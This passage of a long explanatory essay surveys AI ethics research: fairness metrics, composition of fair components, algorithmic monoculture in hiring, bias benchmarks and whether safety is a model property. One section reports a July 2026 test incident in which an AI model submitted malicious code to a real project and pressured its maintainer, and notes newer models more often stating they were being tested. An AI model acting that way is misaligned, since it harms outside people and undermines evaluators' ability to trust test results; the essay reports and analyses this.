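| Fairness and bias | 462 | 13% |
| Transparency and explainability | 405 | 14% |
| Privacy and data governance | 248 | 33% |

In 2023 transparency and explainability led with 393 papers, while security and safety had 276 and fairness had 212. Security and safety was ahead of fairness again in 2024, by 521 papers to 408, so fairness was already behind before 2025. Much of the difference from the earlier counts probably comes from which venues and databases were searched. Fairness dominates at FAccT and among measures in the ACM and IEEE databases, while security and safety are stronger at the big machine-learning conferences. Safety is growing quickly, though, and it belongs to non-maleficence, one of the principles for which Rismani and colleagues found few measures. The Stanford count covers only these four subtopics, so it cannot show whether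 liability or dignity is getting more attention.

Keywords also cannot show whether a safety paper examines a model or the system around it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that. It identifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers among the generative AI research that five leading AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which here means adjusting a model after its initial training, for example with human feedback. Both usually happen before the public uses the product. Company research on bias had declined, leaving that subject to the universities.

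Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes issues that arise when models are used, such as medical and financial applications, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with them. A keyword search will miss some relevant papers, and the study covered only eleven institutions. Still, the organisations that build the most widely used models have shifted their attention from bias towards alignment, while continuing to focus on the model itself.

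### Why researchers choose these problems

What a research group can finish partly explains why research concentrates on a few principles. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe, most of whom had worked together on an EU-funded project. They borrow the idea of a "doable" problem from a study of cancer laboratories. A problem is doable when the experiment, the laboratory's staff and money, and the interests of outsiders such as funders and journals all fit together.

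Fairness was not always doable in this sense. The interviewees recalled that before about 2015, computer scientists cared more about efficiency and scale. One interviewee searched the web for "fair analytics" and found only a job fair for analysts. Early fairness researchers won over their colleagues by training models on biased datasets and showing the results, which made fairness a problem that other computer scientists knew how to judge. Later, metrics and corrections were packaged into ready-made toolkits that companies could ask for.

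Studies of people were harder to fit into research projects, which lasted three to five years and often had less contact with real users as the deadline approached. One researcher who wanted to know how users perceived an algorithm asked his own colleagues to stand in for them. Another sent doctoral students to partner organisations for "short ethnographic studies", which lasted a few days and involved no formal training. The interviewees were interested in such work, and several wanted more of it, but they also had to publish, win grants and keep their staff employed.

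The FAccT figures fit the account given by the ten people, although ten people from one network cannot represent the field. Of 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 14 used Adult (a set of American census records), 13 used COMPAS and 8 used German Credit. Only 23 papers used original data. Researchers with a free dataset and an agreed metric can start work the same day, but they need a bank's cooperation to study how loan officers interpret a score.

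Black and colleagues suspect that the neglected stages are less likely to produce a new quantitative result. They don't test this, but a classroom exercise they describe suggests that those stages are also harder to work on. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, had to explain a harm in a field of their choice and suggest a remedy. Many struggled to connect the harm with a plausible cause. One group said a child-welfare tool harmed Black communities because it had only three racial categories, but it is hard to see how that would produce the disparity.

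Law is another likely cause. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, attribute the interest in fairness partly to its apparent fit with mathematics and partly to existing laws on discrimination and human rights. One of Fahimi's interviewees said that a partner company wanted fairness techniques because of the law, and that "nobody cared about privacy issues until the regulations came out". Another had worked with an insurer that did not consider its models unfair but wanted to be ready for legislation.

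This explains the attention to fairness and privacy better than the preference for correcting models, because the law can discourage such corrections. In 2020 the American lender Upstart and the civil rights organisation NAACP agreed to have a law firm, Relman Colfax, investigate Upstart's lending model for racial discrimination. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the model's approval rates for Black and white applicants. They set aside all the corrections from the fairness literature, apparently because many of these use race to change a model's behaviour. Instead, they tested models with different combinations of inputs until they found one that was less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate. The search took so long that Upstart updated its model before the search was finished.

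A narrow question also makes it easier to show that someone has done their duty. Kaas and colleagues observe that most fairness research considers only the person who receives a prediction, which makes things simpler for developers, regulators and courts. This focus also lets a developer check fairness once, between building a system and launching it. The firm that sells the loan tool could hand over a table of error rates for men and women and consider its task complete. Agreeing on who is responsible for a loan officer's workload, or for the effect of refusals on a district, would be much harder. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested whether the wish for clear accountability guides researchers' choices.

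Strauss and colleagues put more weight on company interests. Firms may avoid studying, or at least publishing, problems that could hurt sales or attract regulators. The shift in company research fits this view, but commercial motives are probably not the full explanation. If they were the main obstacle, universities would probably study high-stakes uses far more often than companies do, but the figures are only 6% for universities and 4% for companies. Limited access to data could explain the low figures at universities, since companies keep the logs of how people use their products and few outsiders can see them.

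Business demand may also play a part, since companies that sell AI models have a reason to study what their customers worry about. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 30% of organisations considered equity and fairness a relevant risk in 2025, and 22% were actively working to reduce it, down from 29% a year earlier. The corresponding figures for 2025 were 74% and 71% for inaccuracy, and 72% and 61% for cybersecurity.

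Selbst and colleagues offer an explanation from inside computer science. Programmers cope with complexity through abstraction: they treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, they describe five "traps" that follow when researchers apply this habit to fairness:

- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system in which fairness has to hold. A researcher may equalise the loan scores and ignore the officers who decide what to do with them.
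- The portability trap is to assume that a solution made for one social setting will suit another, as when a firm reuses the loan tool's fairness constraint to screen job applicants.
- The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness, when people also care about procedures and context and dispute what fairness requires.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it. Loan officers who once visited local businesses may stop going once they have a score.
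- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer involves technology, when the lender might do more good by extending repayment periods.

The solutionism and framing traps could explain why researchers neglect the decision whether to use a model and what people do with its output. A lack of time and access could also explain it. The two explanations reinforce each other in practice, because work that looks beyond the model usually requires the partners and methods that Fahimi's interviewees found hard to obtain.

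### An earlier wave of fairness research

Specialists in educational and employment tests concentrated on the same problem half a century earlier, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) describe in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and publicly funded universities, and people immediately began to ask whether entrance and hiring tests broke the law.

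T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the test maker Educational Testing Service, proposed the first quantitative measure of test bias. She defined a test as biased if a college that used one formula to predict all students' grades from their scores would get predictions that were consistently too high or too low for some group. She checked the SAT, an American college entrance test, at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. She learned the students' race from an admissions office, a list from the NAACP and class photographs.

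Other definitions soon followed. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. In the previous section's loan example, the lender approves 50 people in group A, where 50 would repay, and 32 in group B, where 20 would repay. The ratios are 1 and 1.6, so the lender's model fails Thorndike's test even though it satisfies equalised odds. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described equal precision, now known as predictive parity. Equalised odds appeared in a special journal issue in March 1976.

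These researchers also found that the definitions conflict. In 1971 Richard Darlington rewrote Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria as correlations between group, score and outcome, and proved that the two are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Chouldechova's 2017 result about error rates has much the same exceptions.

Quantitative work on definitions of fairness seems to have stopped after the 1976 special issue. No one could say which definition to prefer, and several researchers had concluded that the choice depended on values that could not be derived from statistics. In 2001, Cole judged that there had been "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness".

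Part of the field turned to individual test questions, and considered a question unbiased if people of equal ability were equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Specialists found this easier to study than the fairness of admissions or hiring, partly because they usually measured ability by the score on the whole test, which the test maker controlled. But if every question disadvantages a group to the same degree, the total score does too, so comparing questions with that score won't detect the bias.

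Cleary had no ready-made dataset and no machine-learning conference to publish in, yet she and her colleagues arrived at much the same formulas as today's computer scientists. This suggests that the law and the appeal of computable quantities are more fundamental causes of the concentration than the habits of present-day researchers. Free datasets and toolkits may have strengthened the concentration, but they can't have been necessary for it.

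The first wave of fairness research, from 1966 to 1976, has so far been a less reliable guide to how long the modern wave will last. Hutchinson and Mitchell date the modern wave from 2011, so it has already lasted longer than the first, and Stanford's count of fairness papers was still rising in 2025. But the first wave stalled over which definition of fairness to use, and a rising number of papers does not mean that researchers have settled that question.

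### The case for starting with solvable problems

A defender of formal work can accept most of these counts and still see nothing wrong, since scientists usually begin with the problems they can solve. Robert Guion, who studied discrimination in hiring, wrote in 1966 that "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence", and the history partly supports him. People couldn't argue sensibly about which fairness criterion to choose until someone had written the criteria down and shown that they conflict. Kaas and colleagues, who want a much broader approach, agree that measurement lets developers quantify the effect of what they do and justify it to others.

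The counts are also a poor guide to how much research each principle needs. Dignity has few measures, for example, but developing 300 more might not protect anyone's dignity. Most of these studies cover computing conferences and journals, and lawyers mostly discuss liability elsewhere, so the studies are not evidence that scholars as a whole neglect it. One of Fahimi's interviewees defended this division of labour, saying that computer scientists should answer computational and statistical questions and leave the political ones to others.

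That division works only if the groups use one another's results, and the evidence for this is less favourable. Black and colleagues found that specialists in human-computer interaction did most of the work identifying how bias enters a project, while machine-learning researchers developed most of the corrections. The interaction specialists often gave too little technical detail for anyone to design a remedy, and the machine-learning researchers mostly adjusted models without asking where the bias had come from.

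Solvability doesn't explain everything that researchers left undone. Suppose some applications to the lender lack an income figure. The developers can delete those records from the training data or fill the gaps with estimates. Research on medical data has shown that two ways of filling gaps can produce models with nearly the same overall accuracy but different disparities in performance between groups. This problem is quantitative, and researchers could study it on the free datasets they already use. Yet Black and colleagues found little work on it, and no tool to help developers choose between the options. The defence therefore justifies starting with fairness metrics, but it doesn't justify continuing to correct finished models while equally tractable problems at earlier stages receive so little attention.

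## Whether a model's properties can settle how a system behaves

The habit of correcting finished models would be easier to defend if a good model reliably produced an acceptable system. Advocates of the system-level approach deny that it does. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI system harms people depends on how its model interacts with the other parts of the system and with the setting.
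2. A test of the model holds those interactions and that setting fixed, or leaves them out.
3. Therefore a model can pass its tests and still be part of an unacceptable system.

The first premise rests on emergence. Kroll and colleagues call a property emergent if it is simple to describe for a whole system but needlessly complicated to describe in terms of the parts. A traffic jam is an example, since one could in principle describe it as several thousand separate decisions to brake. Under this definition, someone who knew all the parts and their interactions might still predict an accident, and the quality of the parts still matters. But separate test results for each part leave out the interactions.

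Boeing's 737 MAX-8 airliner shows why the second premise matters. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and told regulators that the subsystem's successful record in the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence. Kroll and colleagues recount that the MAX-8 version differed in key ways that pilots did not know about, and that a series of fatal accidents followed.

Both premises need qualifying. The first has exceptions, because some guarantees, such as differential privacy, hold in every setting. An engineer can calculate the privacy guarantee for a whole system by adding up the ε values of its parts. The second needs qualifying because tests differ in how much they hold fixed. The firm that sells the loan tool could test it on old files, on this year's applicants, or at one lender with the officers who will use it. It would take an experiment to find out how well the results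 from old files predict the lender's decisions.

### Fair parts in an unfair system

Unlike this privacy guarantee, fairness does not carry over from a system's parts to the whole. Suppose a lender screens applicants with a credit score and an income check. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and each step on its own would pass 50 people from each group. In group A, the same 50 people pass both steps. In group B, the two results are unrelated, so only 25 people pass both.

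| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would pass the credit score | 50 | 50 |
| Would pass the income check | 50 | 50 |
| Pass both | 50 | 25 |
| Pass at least one | 50 | 75 |

Each step satisfies demographic parity exactly, yet group A gets twice as many loans as group B. In group A, 50% of applicants pass the score and all of them also pass the income check, so 50% get loans. In group B, 50% pass the score but only half of those pass the income check, so 25% get loans. An auditor who tests each step on all 200 applicants will not see this difference. To find it, the auditor has to test the income check on only the people who passed the score, which requires knowing that the score comes first.

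Groups could differ in this way because lenders know more about one of them. People in group A might have long financial records, so that both checks reliably approve the same half. People in group B might have such thin records that each check is little better than a coin toss. Which group does better also depends on how the system combines the checks. If the checks belonged to two different lenders and an applicant needed only one approval, 75% of group B would be approved, compared with 50% of group A.

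Unequal steps can also produce equal results. If the score passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the income check passes 40% of A and 60% of B, and the two are independent within each group, then 24% of each group pass both. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) analyse such combinations mathematically in *Fairness Under Composition* and conclude that it is not safe to call a system fair or unfair from tests of its components without understanding the whole. This goes further than the three-step argument above, because it means that even a component's failed test may not show that the system is unfair.

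Most of their proofs concern individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. For each task, a function D(u, v) measures how much two people u and v differ in ways that matter for that task, from 0 to 1. A classifier (a procedure that sorts people into outcomes) is individually fair if, for every pair, their chances of a positive outcome differ by no more than this:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

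The running example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its ad with probability 0.8. A grocery company bids for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Beth with probability 0.1, because Ana is far more likely to want its service. Each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task. But if the grocery company always outbids the employer when both bid, Ana sees the job ad with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and Beth with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

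Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, whatever rule decides between competing bids. They prove only that some individually fair classifiers will combine unfairly, but they think the problem is common in practice. They cite Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers wanted the attention of some groups more.

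This problem has a remedy that is also mathematical. The platform can choose one of the two advertisers at random and run only that advertiser's classifier. If each is equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Beth each see the job ad with probability 0.4. This leaves more ad space empty, since Ana now sees an ad 70% of the time, down from 92%. The platform can do this without changing either classifier, but the employer cannot do it alone. So formal methods can deal with interactions between parts if someone has access to the whole system and a reason to apply them.

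Repeated chances can cause a different problem by widening small gaps between similar people. Suppose two loan applicants differ slightly, and each of three lenders independently approves one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.2. Their chances of getting at least one loan are about 27% and 49%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 22. Dwork and Ilvento show that this widening need not occur when approval is likely. If a group of lenders is individually fair and gives everyone at least an even chance of one approval, it stays fair when joined by another fair lender that gives everyone at least an even chance.

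Group metrics can give false alarms when decisions combine. In one example, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of approval, while half of the other group has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to be approved. Both groups average 75%. After two attempts, the average chances of at least one approval are 93.75% and 87.5%, so parity fails even though all the individuals' chances have moved closer together.

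Group metrics can also miss harm within a group. Suppose sellers of household goods bid heavily for new mothers, and an employer notices that its job ads reach too few women. If it bids more for all women, it will reach more women who are not new mothers but still be outbid for those who are. The ads may then reach men and women at equal rates while new mothers see almost none. The employer may be unable to detect this, because its data are unlikely to include parental status and the law may forbid collecting it. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, by Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, studies a related case in which people can drop out at any stage of a process, as happens in most hiring.

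### One model behind many decisions

The overlap between decisions matters even more when many organisations use the same model. If ten employers each reject half their applicants independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a 0.1% chance (0.5 to the tenth power) of being rejected by all of them. If the employers use the same model with the same inputs and cut-off, that chance rises to 50%. In both cases, an average of five employers accept each applicant. Each employer's rejection rate is also the same, so no audit of a single employer would reveal the difference.

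*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this effect outcome homogenisation and proposes that it will also increase when systems share only some components, such as training data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using the records of pymetrics, which screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The firm usually trained a separate model for each client's role but reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

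Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% at all four. Since the models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, four independent decisions would have produced a rate of roughly 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected rate more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and the actual rate was higher for every number of applications they examined. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is only about 20 people.

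Some of this overlap would occur without a shared vendor. Ten unconnected employers may all reject a weak applicant because they each notice the same weakness. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The number of total rejections there was fairly close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which left the companies few weak candidates to agree on. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of shared software from that of real differences between applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

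They also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, which would be impossible with human recruiters. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, people had to apply to 25 before their risk of being rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

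The same records show that hiring recommendations can pass a fairness test overall but fail it for individual positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions had received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model before using it. The study does not establish why that fell short, but one possible reason is that a job's applicants differed from the people whose data the firm used to build the model.

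Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared model shuts more people out of work. If there are three candidates and two jobs, one person will be jobless however the firms choose. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, even though the first firm turned that person down. In the ten-employer case, employers with unfilled jobs would eventually have to lower their cut-offs. A shared model may change which people go without work, but they find no general reason to expect it to treat any particular group worse. They add that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

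This is a good reply for hiring if the number of jobs is fixed. It is weaker for lending, because a bank that rejects an applicant doesn't have to lend the money to someone else. It also doesn't address the harm to a person who is rejected repeatedly and might have found work sooner under a different arrangement.

A shared model can also make hiring worse even when it is more accurate than the models it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared one. They prove that, under plausible assumptions, the shared ranking can be each firm's best choice whatever the other does, and still lead the two firms to hire worse people on average than if both had used their private rankings. The second firm gains new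 information from an independent ranking but repeats the first firm's mistakes with a shared one. An accuracy test would correctly show that the shared model is more accurate, but not that the firms hire worse people when both use it.

### Whether bias tests predict bias in use

The problems described so far come from combining decisions. A simpler worry is that a test may not predict how the same model behaves on a different task. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for bias in language models.

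Older language software represented each word as a list of numbers. Researchers measured bias in these numbers by checking, for example, whether "he" was closer than "she" to certain occupations. In 2021 Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models to compare such measurements with bias in software that used the numbers for practical tasks, such as detecting hate speech. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that they found no reliable correlation that held across settings.

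Today's language models produce text, so Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with more realistic tasks. They began with artificial tests designed to elicit bias, which they call trick tests. In one, a model reads that a physician hired a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients, and must identify who the pronoun refers to. In another, it continues a fragment such as "accountant is", and researchers compare the probabilities of male and female words.

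They then had seven models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a certain job, short profiles of imaginary customers, and reading exercises for people learning English. They repeated each request 30 or 64 times and counted the male and female pronouns in the results for 40 occupations. They used the same three formulas to measure bias in the trick tests and the writing tasks: how far the model was from an even split, how far it leaned towards men, and how closely it followed stereotypes.

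Three of the models were different sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and the middle size always scored as the least biased of them on the trick tests. It was the least biased in two of the nine combinations of formula and writing task, while a random choice among the three would have identified the least biased model three times on average. Results also differed between writing tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped customer profiles.

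This was a small study of models that are now old, and it covered only gender and occupations. But studies of newer models have had similar results. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a decision-making test and a sentence-completion test gave opposite results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on the same groups of people.

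*MIRAGE* (2026) studies bias against Muslims in six models. It compares how much violent text a prompt produced when a model completed it with how much unequal treatment it produced when a model had to act and make decisions. The correlation between the two was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 38% of the prompts that led to clearly biased decisions had produced little violence in the completions. A developer who used completions to decide which prompts needed attention would have missed those prompts.

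A stereotype can be present in a model without affecting its decision, for instance when the prompt contains better evidence. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* gives this as one reason for the mismatch between a model's stereotypes and its decisions. The design of the tests may be another reason. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) rank models, and finds that agreement between bias benchmarks depends more on their design than on which group the bias affects. Two versions of one benchmark that cover different groups can therefore rank models more similarly than two separate benchmarks that cover the same group.

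One of these benchmarks, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from facts that include race and gender, then checks whether the predictions satisfy demographic parity. Models that did well on tests of knowledge tended to do worse on this benchmark, possibly because knowing about real differences in income makes the predictions less equal. The score may partly measure what a model knows about the world. Tests of general quality can't replace tests of bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines 24 models that can score other models' answers during training, and finds essentially no correlation (−0.09) between their rank on a standard benchmark and the size of their gender bias.

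These results support the system-level argument less directly than they may seem to. Lum and colleagues' bedtime-story test is also a model-level test, because the stories were not read to children, and most of the other studies likewise compare one set of outputs with another. The studies show that a model often has no single level of bias, because bias varies with the task. This is a reason to test the loan tool on the decisions it will inform, but it does not show that such a test would not work.

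The existing benchmarks still have some use. *Redirected, Not Removed* also finds that, in all seven models it examines, stereotyping tends to be stronger for kinds of bias with fewer benchmarks. This is consistent with developers reducing the biases they measure and overlooking the rest, although the study cannot show that benchmarks caused the difference.

### What a model cannot know about its user

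Even a test on a realistic task cannot cover what a user intends to do with the result. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety questions mostly make no sense without a specified context. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment.

A phishing email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document. An honest colleague could send the same words. The harmful part is the document, which the model writing the email has no access to. The model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write all emails, including ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, such as lists of dangerous web addresses and software that scans incoming mail.

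Here the model follows its rules perfectly and still helps a criminal. This differs from the common complaint that users can trick a model into breaking its rules, a problem developers might fix. Similarly, people running a disinformation campaign can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their argument mainly about misuse, and think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that studying models makes sense when people rely on them for legal or medical advice. They also make exceptions within misuse for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

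They first listed intimate images made without a person's consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They still think that refusing all nude images is a reasonable trade-off for a developer. This means a model can be a sensible place for a safeguard even when it lacks the context. Refusing all nude images inconveniences legitimate users much less than refusing all emails.

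Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, builds his reply on that kind of judgement. He agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to blanket statements. Some safety measures belong in the model, others in the system or the setting, and it takes skill to decide which. The two sides differ on where to look first, but they are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that adjusting and testing models is not useless.

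How much context a model has also depends on the system around it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers verify facts about their users, such as membership of a research institution, and use those facts to determine which answers the model may give. The model might then answer a verified laboratory's question about a dangerous pathogen but refuse the same question from an unverified user. An AI agent that writes the email and builds the page behind the link can also see what the page does. Added context makes misuse harder but not impossible, because a careful criminal can still divide the work between separate accounts.

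Monitoring may work better than refusal for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the attack that followed, while a model has to judge each request as it arrives. The provider can monitor requests only when people use the model through its service rather than a downloaded copy.

### Upstream and downstream safety

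McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the assessment of a general model's capabilities and safeguards "upstream", and the assessment of a product where people will use it "downstream". A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail residents. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. An upstream test would not show which of these precautions the robot needs, because that depends on where it will be used.

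Car makers have tried to assess components without knowing where they will be used, an approach called "safety element out of context". One of the paper's authors advised on an electric motor that might drive each wheel separately or sit on the rear axle. Considering every possible arrangement proved more complicated than analysing an actual design, and a general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

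The missing context also makes upstream results hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues observe that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed in tens of percent of cases in some evaluations, while safety engineers may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations. Whether the higher failure rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a safeguard fails, which could be a rude reply in a word game or a wrong dose from a medical pump that can kill someone.

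Findings about a model can still help people assess a finished product. Suppose researchers have shown that a driving model performs worse when conditions differ from its training data. An engineer taking a car from France to Germany can then ask whether the road signs have the same meanings and sizes, and whether the car will still detect them from far enough away. McDermid and colleagues want developers to describe such weaknesses in a form that engineers can use, though they say that working out how to do this needs further research.

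They also borrow the idea of a common mode failure, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of harmful requests, and a separate filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If their mistakes are independent, 1% get through. If both come from the same underlying model and have the same blind spots, as many as 10% may get through, in which case the filter adds no protection. The arithmetic is the same as in the examples of the two screening steps and the ten employers. Testing the chatbot and the filter separately would not show which figure to expect.

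For that reason, McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of proposals to rely on one AI system's assessment of another, unless the two use different models and training data. They are also unsure how strongly anyone can show that a model is incapable of causing serious harm in any realistic setting. If a developer could show this, the model's properties would settle that part of the system's safety, because the model would remain incapable of such harm in a new setting. But testers can try only some of the settings the claim covers.

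### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

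Those two settings explain how the model could reach a real project. Without a connection, the same behaviour would have stayed inside the test, and working safeguards might have blocked it. Anyone assessing the risk therefore had to know how the test was set up, and they could not have learned that from the model's properties.

The settings do not explain why the model attacked. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Missing context of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore a poor explanation. Their essay is mainly about people who misuse models, so the incident limits how far their argument extends but does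 not refute it.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that training can change this behaviour and supports O'Keefe's view that some safety work belongs in the model. But the newer models' output also stated more often that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may depend on recognising a test, which would make it less reliable in ordinary use. When asked separately whether such an attack was harmful, Mythos 5 often answered correctly, but an evaluator who had asked only that would have learned little about how it would act.

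## Ethical risks in the data

Most of the tests in the previous section start with a finished model. By then, people have decided whose records to collect, what to measure and what the model should predict. Any of these decisions can wrong someone before training starts.

### Three kinds of bias in data

People often blame unfair results on "biased data". Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that this phrase covers too many different problems to help anyone fix them. They distinguish six sources of harm in building and using a model, and *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) lists seven from a later version of their framework. Three of the sources arise while people produce the data:

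- Historical bias arises when accurate data reflect a state of the world that the model should not reproduce. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Image results for "CEO" that match this figure are accurate but may reinforce a stereotype, and Google changed its results to show more women.
- Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some people or places. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A model trained on them was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America or Western Europe.
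- Measurement bias arises when a recorded quantity stands in for something else and does so differently for different groups. If managers watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will record more of its mistakes, and may then watch that group even more closely.

Representation bias can occur even in a random sample. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it will make up about 5% of the sample, which may be too few people for the model to learn from.

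*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes explicit that identifying historical bias depends on a judgement about how equal groups are or ought to be. Suppose the records show that one group of loan applicants earns less than another. Someone who thinks the groups would earn the same in a just society will see historical bias in these records, even if they are accurate, while someone who thinks the groups already earn the same will suspect measurement bias. The records alone are not enough to determine who is right.

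The kind of bias determines the remedy. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model for rating job candidates seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the model's ratings don't change, because it learns from ratings by people who underrated women.

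In Suresh and Guttag's notation, a function s selects people from the population, while r and t turn their real characteristics and outcomes into recorded ones. Collecting more pictures of women changes s, the source of the detector's problem. The hiring model's problem comes from t, which replaces a candidate's real ability with someone's rating of it. Additional records will contain the same bias if t stays the same.

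### Health costs as a substitute for health needs

The American health-care model that left out many sick Black patients had a fault in the target it predicted. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had unusually good access to this commercial product. They could see its inputs, scores and target, and could link the scores to patients' medical records. Industry estimates suggest that hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

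The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients above the 55th percentile.

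The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic illnesses, an unbiased tool satisfies:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

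To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then replaced health with cost in the same formula, and the disparity almost disappeared. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The tool predicted cost, as its makers had trained it to do, about equally well for both groups.

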